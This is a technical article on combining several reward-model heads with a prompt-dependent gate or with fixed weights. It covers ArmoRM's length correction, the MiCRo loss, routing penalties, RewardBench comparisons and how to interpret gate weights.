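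The final coefficient on the verbosity score is therefore g_verb − Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ, which is negative whenever the corrections add up to more than the verbosity head's own weight. Suppose the gate gives 0.6 to helpfulness, 0.3 to correctness and 0.1 to verbosity, with λ values of 0.5, 0.4 and 1. (The verbosity head needs λ = 1 because only subtracting its whole score removes the correlation.) The coefficient is then 0.1 − (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.10) = −0.42, although all three gating weights are positive.

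In RLHFlow's example with the synonyms, verbosity has a coefficient of −0.109, the second largest in absolute value. The example code prints these final coefficients, which are different from the gate's own outputs. The gate's outputs are available separately.

The constants λᵢ are the same for every prompt, but the total penalty varies with the gating weights. If people prefer long answers to a certain kind of prompt, the gate can reduce the penalty by moving weight to heads with a small λ. However, because the gate mixes the heads differently for each prompt, the final score may still correlate with verbosity on UltraFeedback, even though each corrected head does not. The correction also removes correlation with the verbosity head's prediction rather than with the number of tokens, and it may not hold on data unlike UltraFeedback.

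### Two losses for latent heads

ArmoRM's loss compares blended scores, which is safe because its heads are frozen. Latent heads learn at the same time as the gate, so the loss also determines what they become. Let Δₖ be latent head k's score difference. A developer could apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the weighted score, as in ArmoRM, or use the loss that Shen and colleagues chose for MiCRo. With σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the two are:

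weighted score: −log σ(Σₖ gₖΔₖ)

MiCRo: −log Σₖ gₖσ(Δₖ)

MiCRo's loss converts each head's difference into a probability, then averages the probabilities. In MiCRo, gₖ is the chance that the label came from hidden group k.

The two losses train the heads differently. Suppose two heads have equal weights and score differences of 1 and −3, so the first agrees with the recorded choice and the second strongly disagrees.

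| | Gradient on head 1's difference | Gradient on head 2's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| MiCRo | −0.25 | −0.06 |

With the weighted score, the blend is wrong, and training pushes both heads equally hard to correct it. Head 1 moves further than necessary to make up for head 2. Jacobs and colleagues warned about this problem in 1991. With MiCRo's loss, head 1 gets more than four times as much of the correction as head 2, because it already explains the label better. Head 2 can largely keep its different scoring, which may suit another group's labels.

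MiCRo's loss doesn't always match the way developers use the finished model. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains with this loss but scores responses with the weighted average of the heads' scores, which can favour a different response. For example, suppose two heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their scores for the first response minus their scores for the second are 1 and −4. The weighted average of the heads' probabilities is 0.52 in favour of the first response, but the weighted score difference is −0.5, which favours the second. Developers should therefore measure accuracy with the formula the model will use in practice.

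### When a gate fails to select

A gate may give nearly the same weights to every prompt. Routing entropy measures how evenly it spreads them. For K heads, the routing entropy of one prompt is

H(g) / log K, where H(g) = −Σₖ gₖ log gₖ

It is 1 if all the weights are equal and 0 if one head has all the weight. An equal split between two of five heads gives 0.43.

Wang, Mu and colleagues measured this on SHP, a dataset of Reddit questions in which votes show which of two answers people preferred. They grouped 16 of its forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) and left out two forums whose posts have prefixes that reveal their source. They trained five latent heads and a gate with one hidden layer of 128 units on 36,000 pairs. The backbone was the same frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model that Shen and colleagues had used. They did not use the categories in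 training.

An ordinary gate trained only with MiCRo's loss had an average routing entropy of 0.996, the value for a gate that gives one head about 25% of the weight and each of the other four about 19%. With MiCRo's first training stage, which adds one term to this loss, routing entropy was 1.000.

MiCRo's loss function explains its result. To stop one head from dominating, Shen and colleagues add α Σₖ gₖ log gₖ to the loss, with α = 0.5. This term is lowest when the weights are equal. With five heads, putting all the weight on one raises the term by 0.5 × log 5 = 0.80. Guessing on every pair gives a prediction loss of only 0.69, so even perfect predictions from a single head could hardly make up for that increase. However, Shen and colleagues meant this gate as a starting point. In a second stage, which the SHP comparison leaves out, they train it further on examples that describe what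 the user wants.

The ordinary gate has no such term. A likely explanation is that similar heads and equal weights sustain each other. Under MiCRo's loss, the gradient on the gate's logit k is −gₖ(pₖ − P)/P, where pₖ is head k's probability for the recorded choice and P is the weighted average. If all the heads give similar probabilities, this gradient is close to zero, so training barely pushes the gate to favor any head. If the gate weights the heads equally, they all train on the same pairs with the same weight, and little pushes them to become different. In the ordinary model, the average correlation between the heads' score differences was 0.59.

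### Penalties for sparsity, balance and diversity

Wang, Mu and colleagues try to break this cycle by adding three penalties to the loss while leaving the architecture unchanged.

| Penalty | Formula | Multiplier | Lowest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | average over prompts of H(g(x)) / log K | 0.5 | each prompt uses one head |
| Balance | −H(ḡ) / log K, where ḡ is the average of the weights in a batch | 0.5 | all heads get equal use across prompts |
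| Diversity | average over pairs of heads of corr(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)² | 2.0 | the heads' score differences are uncorrelated |

The sparsity and balance penalties only work together. With two heads and a batch of two prompts, a gate that gives both heads equal weight on both prompts has a sparsity penalty of 0.5 and a balance penalty of −0.5, for a total of 0. If the gate uses the same head for both prompts, both penalties are 0, so the total is still 0. The loss falls only if the gate distinguishes the prompts by using a different head for each. The sparsity penalty is then 0 and the balance penalty is −0.5, for a total of −0.5.

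These two penalties reward any division of the prompts among the heads, even an arbitrary one. The diversity penalty makes the division matter by pushing the heads to differ, so that the choice of head affects the predictions.

On SHP, Wang, Mu and colleagues labelled each head with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts where it had the most weight. They then measured expert purity and specialisation on test data. Expert purity is the share of a head's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its category. Specialisation is the head's accuracy on its category minus the average accuracy of all five heads on that category. They averaged the results over three runs.

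| Model | Accuracy | Routing entropy | Head correlation | Expert purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.7% | – | – | – | – |
| Ordinary gate | 72.9% | 0.996 | 0.594 | 60.8% | −0.4 |
| MiCRo, first stage | 72.6% | 1.000 | 0.525 | 50.3% | 0.2 |
| With the three penalties | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.010 | 84.8% | 5.6 |

The gate with penalties clearly selects heads based on the prompt, and it was the only one whose heads covered all four categories in every run. It gave one academic head 97% of the weight for a question about electrons in an atomic shell, and gave the other academic head most of the weight for a question about the history of philosophy. For a question about why garlic should rest before cooking, it gave 88% to the cooking head and 12% to the science head, which is reasonable because the question was about a chemical reaction.

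The mix of categories affects purity. Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so a head labelled academic would score about 41% if its top prompts were random. MiCRo's 50.3% is not far above that. Because purity depends only on the order of the weights, a gate whose weights hardly differ between prompts can still have fairly high purity, as the ordinary gate does.

Selection was 2.7 points less accurate than the ordinary gate. Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute the loss to misrouting, because on academic and professional questions the head with the highest average accuracy did not get the most weight. In one run, the best head on academic questions was 69.5% accurate and got 24% of the weight, while another that was 65.8% accurate got 36%. But the whole model scored 70.5% on those questions, higher than any of its heads alone, so the gate must have combined the heads usefully, even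 if it could have done better.

It is unclear how much the penalties lower the gate's score. In a single run with the same random seed, the ordinary gate scored 70.7% and the gate with penalties 69.6%. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained 20 heads on a large mixed collection of preferences, the ordinary gate scored 84.8% and the gate with penalties 83.8%, but the gap disappeared when they changed the backbone to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On data from LMArena, where users compare chatbots, the ordinary gate scored 61.1% and the gate with penalties 60.2%, but a single head beat both with 64.6%.

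The ordinary gate's lead over a single head on SHP also doesn't show that selection helps. The gate gives its five linear heads nearly equal weights for every prompt, so together they are nearly equivalent to one linear head with their averaged parameters. The gain must come mostly from how the heads were trained.

These penalties may not suit named heads. The diversity penalty has no effect on frozen heads. The sparsity penalty would push ArmoRM's gate towards a single objective per prompt, but a good answer to a medical question may need to be correct, clear and safe at once. Latent heads like those trained on SHP can divide prompts by topic because each learns a complete ranking of answers.

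### Checks during training

Even before training starts, the gate should output identical weights for the two responses in a pair. If it doesn't, the code has probably misplaced the end of the prompt and is passing features from inside the response to the gate. The two-head example above is also a convenient test for the gradient.

The developer should set aside whole prompts for validation, not individual pairs. UltraFeedback's 340,000 pairs come from 240,000 rated responses, so many prompts must appear in several pairs. If the same prompt is in both the training and validation data, a gate that has memorised the prompt will appear to generalise. Training for ten passes through the data makes memorisation more likely.

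Early in training, it helps to log β and the typical size of βΔR. If βΔR stays close to zero, every probability is near 0.5, the loss stays near 0.69, and the gate learns mainly from the size of the heads' differences. If βΔR is very large for most pairs, a few confident mistakes dominate the loss.

Accuracy alone won't reveal whether the gate selects. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained the SHP model with 27 combinations of the three multipliers, one run each. These five runs show the main outcomes:

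| Sparsity, balance, diversity | Routing entropy | Entropy of average weights | Head correlation | Expert purity | Specialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 74.4% | −1.0 | 70.7% |
| 0.5, 0, 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.027 | 44.0% | −0.9 | 71.2% |
| 1, 0.5, 2 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 92.0% | 1.4 | 70.5% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 43.2% | 0.1 | 71.4% |
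| 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 85.6% | 5.8 | 69.6% |

A gate that selects heads by prompt has low routing entropy and a high entropy of average weights, so the developer needs to log both. With no penalties, the gate spread its weight evenly on every prompt, and both entropies were high. With settings of 0.5, 0 and 2, it collapsed onto one head, and both were zero. The run with settings of 1, 0.5 and 2 came close to collapse but had the highest purity of all 27 runs.

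Even that combination isn't enough. With settings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the gate sends different prompts to different heads, but the heads rank responses in almost the same way, so the choice of head hardly matters. The developer should also track the correlation between the heads' score differences, and check whether each head is more accurate than the others on the prompts where it has the most weight. Only the last run in the table passes all these checks, and it has the lowest accuracy of the five.

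Wang, Mu and colleagues recommend starting with multipliers that have worked before, then adjusting sparsity and balance until the gate neither collapses onto one head nor spreads its weight evenly. They suggest adjusting the diversity multiplier afterwards. They also randomly switch off 20% of the gate's units during training (dropout) and add noise to the gate to discourage collapse. In their experience, the heads need fairly long training before they specialise.

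Correlating the gate's weights across prompts is also useful when there are many heads. In the 20-head model, three heads all handled requests for advice, and the weights of one had correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 with those of the other two. The diversity penalty doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the heads' scores. Such heads may be candidates for merging, or a sign that the model has more heads than the data can support. When Wang, Mu and colleagues increased the number of heads from 10 to 50, specialisation fell steadily.

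For a model with a length correction, the developer should measure how the final score correlates with verbosity and with the number of tokens on held-out prompts. Repeating the training with several random seeds is also worthwhile. On SHP, the ordinary gate's accuracy was 70.7% in the single run and 72.9% on average over three runs, a difference almost as large as the drop in accuracy that the penalties appeared to cause.

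Lastly, the developer should train one fixed set of weights for all prompts, using the same pairs and the same loss, as Wang and colleagues did for ArmoRM. A gate can pass every other check and still rank responses no better than fixed weights do.

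## Deciding whether a gate beats fixed weights

A gate can copy fixed weights by giving every prompt the same output, so the best gate ranks responses at least as well as the best fixed weights. *Evolutionary Soups* proves a similar result for gates that mix experts inside a language model. But training may not find the best gate, and a gate overfits more easily than fixed weights. Whether a gate is worth adding depends on how often prompts require opposite trade-offs and how well the heads already handle them.

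### A case that fixed weights get wrong

Suppose a reward model has one head for helpfulness and one for safety, and has to rank two responses to each of two requests. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Request and response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous: comply | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dangerous: refuse | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Harmless: answer | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Harmless: refuse | 0.4 | 0.9 |

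Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on helpfulness. Refusing the dangerous request gains 0.8 on safety and loses 0.7 on helpfulness, so it wins if

0.8w > 0.7(1 − w), which means w > 0.467

Answering the harmless request gains 0.3 on helpfulness and loses 0.5 on safety, so it wins if

0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w, which means w < 0.375

No fixed weight meets both conditions. Below 0.375, the model ranks complying with the dangerous request first. Above 0.467, it ranks refusal first on both requests. A weight between 0.375 and 0.467 is the worst choice because it gets both pairs wrong. At 0.42, for example, complying with the dangerous request scores 0.564 and refusing scores 0.494, while refusing the harmless request scores 0.610 and answering scores 0.574.

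A gate that outputs a safety weight of 0.7 for the dangerous request and 0.2 for the harmless one ranks both pairs correctly. For the dangerous request, refusing scores 0.69 and answering scores 0.34. For the harmless one, answering scores 0.64 and refusing scores 0.50.

The conflict depends on the safety head giving only 0.4 to a good answer to a harmless request. That score could be a mistake. If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, the head may score the answer low because of the word "kill". If it had scored the answer 0.9, answering would beat refusing at any safety weight below 1, and a fixed weight of 0.5 would rank both pairs correctly. The developer could then repair the head instead of adding a gate. The low score could also be accurate, as with a question about medicine doses where a useful answer carries a small risk that most people accept. In that case the score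 needs no correction, and the two requests need different weights.

### The case against changing the weights

The same numbers also provide an argument against gating. The gate's two choices, refusing the dangerous request and answering the harmless one, have a total helpfulness of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 and a total safety of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Now consider a model that always refuses the harmless request and complies with the dangerous one half the time:

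helpfulness: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.95

safety: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.4

This model behaves absurdly, yet it beats the gate's choices on both totals.

The gate loses because it trades safety for helpfulness at two different rates. On the dangerous request, the safety weight is 0.7, so a point of safety is worth 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 points of helpfulness. On the harmless request, the weight is 0.2, so a point of safety is worth only 0.25. The gate therefore gives up 0.5 points of safety on the harmless request to gain 0.3 of helpfulness, but gives up much more helpfulness for each point of safety on the dangerous one. Reversing some of these trades could improve the combined result across the two requests.

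The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Responses chosen with fixed positive weights have the highest weighted total, so no alternative can beat them on every objective. If no fixed weights can reproduce a gate's choices, then by a standard theorem about linear inequalities, some mixture of the other responses has at least as high a total on every objective.

However, this is a serious problem only if a point of safety is worth the same on every prompt. The absurd model gains 0.5 points of safety by refusing a harmless request and loses 0.4 by giving dangerous instructions half the time. If a point on the dangerous request is worth more than 1.25 times as much as a point on the harmless one, the absurd model's safety advantage disappears. The true ratio is surely much higher, because refusing the harmless request may prevent no injury, while the instructions could cause one.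 The helpfulness total has the same problem, since it includes 0.35 points for helping with something the developer wants the model to refuse.

A fixed weight is better for some objectives, such as the cost of generating an answer, because a token costs the same whatever the prompt is about. A gate that penalises length heavily on history questions and lightly on cooking questions may cut useful text from the history answers and leave padding in the cooking answers. A developer should apply the same penalty per token to every prompt and rely on the quality heads to reward longer answers when the extra text is useful.

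### What the heads already know about the prompt

Fixed weights over linear heads amount to a single linear head, the same for every prompt. With a gate, the score becomes

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)(wᵢ · f(x, y)) = (Σᵢ gᵢ(x)wᵢ) · f(x, y)

so each prompt x gets its own linear head.

Even a single linear head can respond to context, because its features reflect the prompt as well as the response. The backbone may have one feature that is active when a response refuses a dangerous request and another that is active when it refuses a harmless one. A single head can then give the first a positive weight and the second a negative weight, and rank both pairs in the example correctly. Training a backbone on people's overall preferences, as was done for ArmoRM's, encourages such features to form. A gate helps only where they are missing or unreliable.

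Before training a gate over two heads, a developer can estimate the most it could improve on fixed weights. Suppose that on 1,000 held-out pairs, both heads score the preferred response higher in 780 and lower in 70, and the heads disagree in the other 150. Any non-negative weights, fixed or gated, will rank the 780 correctly and the 70 incorrectly, so only the 150 disputed pairs can change. If the best fixed weight ranks 105 of those correctly, its accuracy is 88.5%, and a perfect gate would reach at most 93.0%. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the 150 labels are noise and the gate sees only the prompt when it chooses weights.

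This ceiling is useless with 19 heads, because at least one will score the preferred response higher in almost every pair. A better test is to sort the prompts into broad kinds, such as maths, code, advice and sensitive requests, and fit separate fixed weights for each kind. If these weights rank held-out pairs no better than one common set, a gate probably has little to learn from the prompts, at least at that level of detail.

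### One prompt still gets one set of weights

A gate changes the weights between prompts, but for any one prompt the score is still a weighted sum. It therefore can't express a rule such as "choose the most helpful response with a safety score of at least 0.5". Suppose one prompt has these three responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Rank under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
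| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3 |

A beats B only if the safety weight is below 0.5, and B beats C only if it is above 0.5. The gate outputs one safety weight for the prompt, so it can't meet both conditions. A never wins outright at any weight. C wins below 0.5, which breaks the rule, and B, the least helpful of the three, wins above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all three tie at 0.70.

A developer who needs a safety floor should therefore write one into the reward rather than hope the gate will learn it. Even multiplying the two scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-5's safety-related prompts, ranks these responses correctly (0.48, 0.45 and 0.40).

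### ArmoRM's comparison on RewardBench

The best-known direct test of a gate against fixed weights is in the ArmoRM paper. Wang and colleagues kept the 19 heads and the length correction but replaced the gate with one set of weights for all prompts, trained in the same way. They compared the two versions on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in its four main categories. In each task, the reward model has to score the better of two responses to a prompt higher.

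*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the categories test. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety pairs a refusal with a response that complies with an unsafe request. Reasoning pairs correct and incorrect answers to maths and coding problems. The ArmoRM paper also includes older preference data, at half the weight of each main category.

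| | Original Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM, learned fixed weights | ArmoRM, gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Older data | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |

The gate raises the overall score by 4.1 points. Chat Hard contributes 3.2 points, Reasoning 1.1 and Safety 0.4, but losses on Chat and the older data cancel out the Safety gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that adapting the weights to the prompt is particularly useful in complex and nuanced cases.

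The Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scores only 1.3 points lower overall than ArmoRM with fixed weights, though it scores 6.1 points lower on Reasoning. The small overall gap is unsurprising, because both models are single linear heads on the same features. Combining ArmoRM's 19 linear scores with fixed weights produces just one linear score.

Wang and colleagues use safety as the motivating case for the gate, yet the gate raised the Safety score by only 2.0 points. If the category has about 750 tasks, a quarter of the total, that is a difference of 15 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The gain is probably small because the safety head already takes the prompt into account, so fixed weights get 90.2% right and leave little to fix. A single Safety score also doesn't show which mistakes remain. A developer would want separate results for dangerous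 requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a gate should reduce errors on one without adding errors on the other.

### Does the training data explain the gain?

The gate's training data resembles parts of the benchmark. It includes about 130,000 pairs on maths and code, the two subjects that Reasoning tests. The fixed weights were trained on the same pairs but had to suit all ten datasets at once, whereas the gate could learn one set of weights for maths and another for conversation. Gates are meant to do this, so the 4.8-point gain on Reasoning is a real success. But these are familiar kinds of prompt, and the gate may do worse on kinds missing from its training data. Wang and colleagues also don't report checking whether any test items appear in the training data.

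Resemblance can't explain the whole pattern. The gate's two safety-related datasets have more pairs than its maths and code datasets combined, yet Safety gained less than Reasoning. Chat Hard gained most, although half the training pairs come from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which seem poor preparation for it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on either dataset scored below 55% on Chat Hard, where guessing gives 50%.

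### The missing control

Wang and colleagues don't report a score for using the gate's average weights on every prompt. Without that control, it is unclear whether the gate scored higher because its weights vary or because they are better on average. If the average weights scored 88.5, for example, 3.6 of the 4.1 points would come from better average weights. If they scored 85, nearly all the gain would come from adapting the weights to the prompt.

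Learned fixed weights should do at least as well on the training loss as the gate's average weights. Fitting them amounts to logistic regression on 19 score differences with non-negative coefficients, and a standard solver can find the optimum. But the weights that best fit the training pairs aren't necessarily the best ones for RewardBench. More than half the pairs come from UltraFeedback and the Prometheus 2 collection, so fixed weights have to lean towards the preferences in those two datasets. A gate can apply those preferences only to prompts like the ones in those datasets, so its average weights may be different and work better on RewardBench.

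This is a realistic possibility because Wang, Mu and colleagues found that a gate beat a single head by 2.2 points while giving nearly equal weights to every prompt.

A second useful control would be an unrestricted linear head trained on the same million pairs. This head would have 4,096 weights on the backbone, whereas the fixed version of ArmoRM could adjust only 19. If the linear head matched the gate, the gain would come from fitting the preference data more closely rather than from changing the weights between prompts.

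Both controls would be quick to run. With the features already saved, Wang and colleagues trained their gate in less than ten minutes. At that speed, a developer can also repeat each version with several random seeds, which matters for small differences like the 2.0 points on Safety.

### Strong reward models without a gate

The highest scores on RewardBench in 2024 came from models without gates. These scores average only the four main categories, so ArmoRM's score is higher here than in the table above.

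| Reward model | Parameters | How it produces one score | Average | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | learned fixed weights | 86.1 | 62.3 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | gate | 90.8 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70 billion | tuned fixed weights | 88.8 | 80.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 340 billion | tuned fixed weights | 92.0 | 87.1 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 70 billion | five weighted heads | 92.4 | 85.5 |
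| HelpSteer2-Preference | 70 billion | helpfulness head only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 70 billion | one Bradley-Terry score | 94.1 | 85.7 |

For the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, Wang, Dong and colleagues used these weights:

0.30 helpfulness + 0.74 correctness + 0.46 coherence + 0.47 complexity − 0.33 verbosity

The negative weight on verbosity directly does the job of ArmoRM's length correction. The weights come from a search in steps of 0.01, apparently on RewardBench itself, which gives the model an unfair advantage. The advantage is probably small, since searching only whole-number weights lowered the score by just 0.2 points.

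This also suggests that the exact weights hardly matter for these five heads, which makes sense when helpfulness and correctness are so highly correlated. A gate could still help. If changing the weights corrects the order of some pairs and reverses an equal number that were right, the average stays the same, but a gate might keep the corrections and avoid the new errors. To find out, a developer would have to count how many individual pairs change order.

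The HelpSteer2 models show that a model can do well on Chat Hard without a gate, but they are about 9 and 42 times as large as ArmoRM, so they don't show that fixed weights are better. Good data seems to matter more than a gate. When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on other datasets, it scored 54.6 on Chat Hard with HH-RLHF, 59.2 with Open Assistant and 59.7 with the original HelpSteer. Training it on HelpSteer2 raised the score to 80.3, a bigger improvement than ArmoRM's gate achieved.

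Their successor does not use weighted heads. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, slightly better than the 92.4 for one trained on all five qualities. They then started Bradley-Terry training from the helpfulness model, giving more weight to pairs where people had a stronger preference. The resulting model scored 93.7, and a further step called ExPO raised that to 94.1, the best score among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. Newer benchmarks are harder, but this result shows that a developer who only wants accurate rankings may not need separate objectives.

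### Do different weights change what a model learns?

When a reward model will be used to train another model, the developer needs to know whether changing the weights changes the trained model as intended, as well as whether the rankings are accurate. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a high score on a benchmark of ranking accuracy is a prerequisite for successful training but doesn't guarantee it.

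*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) compares rewards whose weights were set by hand. The researchers trained two language models to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. Software scored each diagram on syntax, readability and similarity to a reference diagram. One reward weighted the three scores equally, and three others gave one score 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. The paper reports that equal weights worked best and that giving a quality more weight generally didn't improve it.

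This is true of the models that were first fine-tuned on example diagrams, but the results for models without fine-tuning look quite different. Each cell gives the score on the emphasised quality, first with equal weights and then with the extra weight.

| Fine-tuned first | Emphasised quality | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Syntax | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.888 → 0.881 |
| Yes | Readability | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.923 → 0.946 |
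| Yes | Similarity | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.567 → 0.548 |
| No | Syntax | 0.664 → 0.769 | 0.875 → 0.898 |
| No | Readability | 0.885 → 0.929 | 0.920 → 0.938 |
| No | Similarity | 0.546 → 0.588 | 0.601 → 0.594 |

The extra weight helped in one of six cases with fine-tuned models and in five without fine-tuning. The averages include only valid diagrams, and some models produced few of them. The 0.769 for syntax comes from 26 of 105 attempts.

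Differences between training runs may explain much of this. Rombach and colleagues trained each version only once, but two of the versions used mathematically identical equal-weight rewards, implemented in separate code. For the Llama model without fine-tuning, one gave a syntax score of 0.664 and the other 0.839. That gap is larger than every change in the table except the drop from 0.926 to 0.662. The study is therefore weak evidence that hand-set weights can't steer training. It does give developers good reason not to judge any weighting, fixed or gated, by a single run.

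### Learning the trade-off from labels

Another option is to apply the prompt-dependent weights when making the training labels, then train an ordinary head on those labels. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness and harmlessness and chose one of five weightings, from helpfulness only to harmlessness only. The average weight on harmlessness varied considerably even among sensitive topics. It was 0.72 for questions about hacking and 0.38 for discriminatory depictions.

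They then compared three reward models with the same 7-billion-parameter backbone. The table shows how often each model ranked pairs in the same order as the weighted labels, counting only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points.

| Design | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single | one head predicts the weighted score | 79.1% |
| Sequential | two heads learn first and are then frozen; a small network combines their scores | 85.5% |
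| Parallel | heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score learn together | 96.3% |

The sequential design is the closest to fixed weights, because its combining network takes only the two scores as input and has no direct information about the question's topic. The parallel design, whose third head can use everything the backbone encodes about the question, is 10.8 points more accurate. But the single head has the same access to the question and does worst, so that access can't fully explain the improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute it to training the heads jointly, which lets the separate ratings improve the features that the weighted head uses.

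The comparison includes neither fixed weights nor a gate, and it favours prompt-dependent weighting because GPT-4o's weightings helped produce the correct answers in the test. The parallel design is still a serious alternative to a gate, because its weighted head learned the trade-offs without a separate network to choose the weights. However, a developer can't look up which weights it used for a particular question.

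### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent test of switching an objective on and off by prompt comes from image generation. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with a preference score, a check that the image contained what the user asked for, and a constraint score that penalised unrequested additions. The constraint score suits a request for a plain product photo but not one for an Impressionist country road, where adding flowers is a reasonable artistic choice.

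Their gate is a label rather than a trained network. A language model classified each prompt in advance as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint score counted only for strict prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the classifier 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. A similar gate controlled detectors for two known faults, garbled text and unwanted photorealism, so a photorealistic image received no penalty if the user had asked for one.

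The table shows how often judges preferred the trained model's images to the original model's on 1,000 prompts. In each cell, the first figure is from Gemini 3.5 Flash and the second from GPT-5.4.

| What the gate controls | Preference model | Applied to every prompt | Applied where relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint score | Arena | 60.5%, 55.6% | 64.2%, 56.2% |
| Constraint score | PickScore | 52.0%, 49.9% | 58.1%, 61.1% |
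| Fault detectors | Arena | 55.9%, 50.0% | 63.5%, 56.7% |
| Fault detectors | PickScore | 57.0%, 55.2% | 57.1%, 58.5% |

The gated version wins all eight comparisons, by margins ranging from a fraction of a point to 11 points. With PickScore, applying the constraint to every prompt was worse than leaving it out, so a wrong fixed weight can do more harm than no weight. Ban and colleagues ran each version with one random seed and picked the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts, so the small differences mean little.

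Their experiment is missing the same control that ArmoRM's is missing. Applying the constraint score only to strict prompts also lowers its average weight, and they didn't test a smaller fixed weight on every prompt. The experiment is still the best evidence that prompt-dependent rewards can improve a trained model, and it needed only a crude gate with two settings.

Two other studies vary the weights based on something other than what the prompt calls for. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos, with rewards for accuracy, format and brevity. For each prompt, their method generates a group of responses, calculates how the rewards correlate across the group, and chooses the weights that minimise the variance of the combined, standardised reward. If two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is unrelated,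 the weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49, so the two similar rewards together count about as much as the third. Compared with carefully hand-tuned fixed weights, the method gave similar accuracy with 13 to 39% fewer tokens and required no search for good weights.

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), the weights change during training but are the same for all prompts at any given moment. This produced better overall trade-offs than fixed weights with two of three training algorithms, and with the third it improved conciseness and clarity. Results like this make fixed weights a weak baseline for a gate in reinforcement learning, because a simple schedule might provide some of the gate's apparent advantage.

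### Choosing between them

A single score is a sensible default when nobody needs to see the separate objectives. It avoids having to weight them, and the model with the best RewardBench result in October 2024 used this approach.

Fixed weights are justified when a point on each objective has about the same value for every prompt, or when the best weights are similar across different kinds of prompt. They also suit a developer with good ratings but few preference pairs, since a person can set five weights by hand, while a gate has to learn them from preference pairs. They are easy to explain and check. If they fail on only a few prompts because one head misjudges the responses, retraining that head is a more direct fix.

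If the developer already knows which prompts need different treatment, a classifier with a few labels may be enough. Ban and colleagues' results support this. People can also check the labels one by one.

A learned gate makes sense when held-out preferences clearly favor opposite trade-offs for different prompts, the right trade-off can be predicted from the prompt, and there are enough pairs of each kind to learn from. Over several training runs, it should then beat the best fixed weights, its own average weights applied to every prompt, and one linear head trained on the same pairs. The test should include kinds of prompt absent from the gate's training data, with separate results for each kind, because an overall gain can hide a loss on one kind, such as ArmoRM's 2.5-point loss on Chat.

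## Reading what the gate's weights say about a judgement

A gate can improve a reward model's rankings without making them easier to understand. Wang and colleagues wanted ArmoRM to do both. They presented it as a model that lets people inspect the reasons for its scores and correct them if necessary, because every score comes from named parts with visible weights. RLHFlow's own example shows why those weights need careful interpretation.

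### Code complexity in a list of synonyms

The example asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and prints the three coefficients with the largest absolute values.

| Head | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The length correction makes the verbosity coefficient negative. It changes no other coefficient, so 0.199 is the gate's own weight for code complexity, nearly four times the 0.053 that each head would get from an even split.

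Nothing in the gate's training prevents this, because the gate isn't given the heads' names. The backbone features that are active for complex code may also be active for varied or precise wording. If so, the code-complexity head could be useful on a vocabulary question despite its name.

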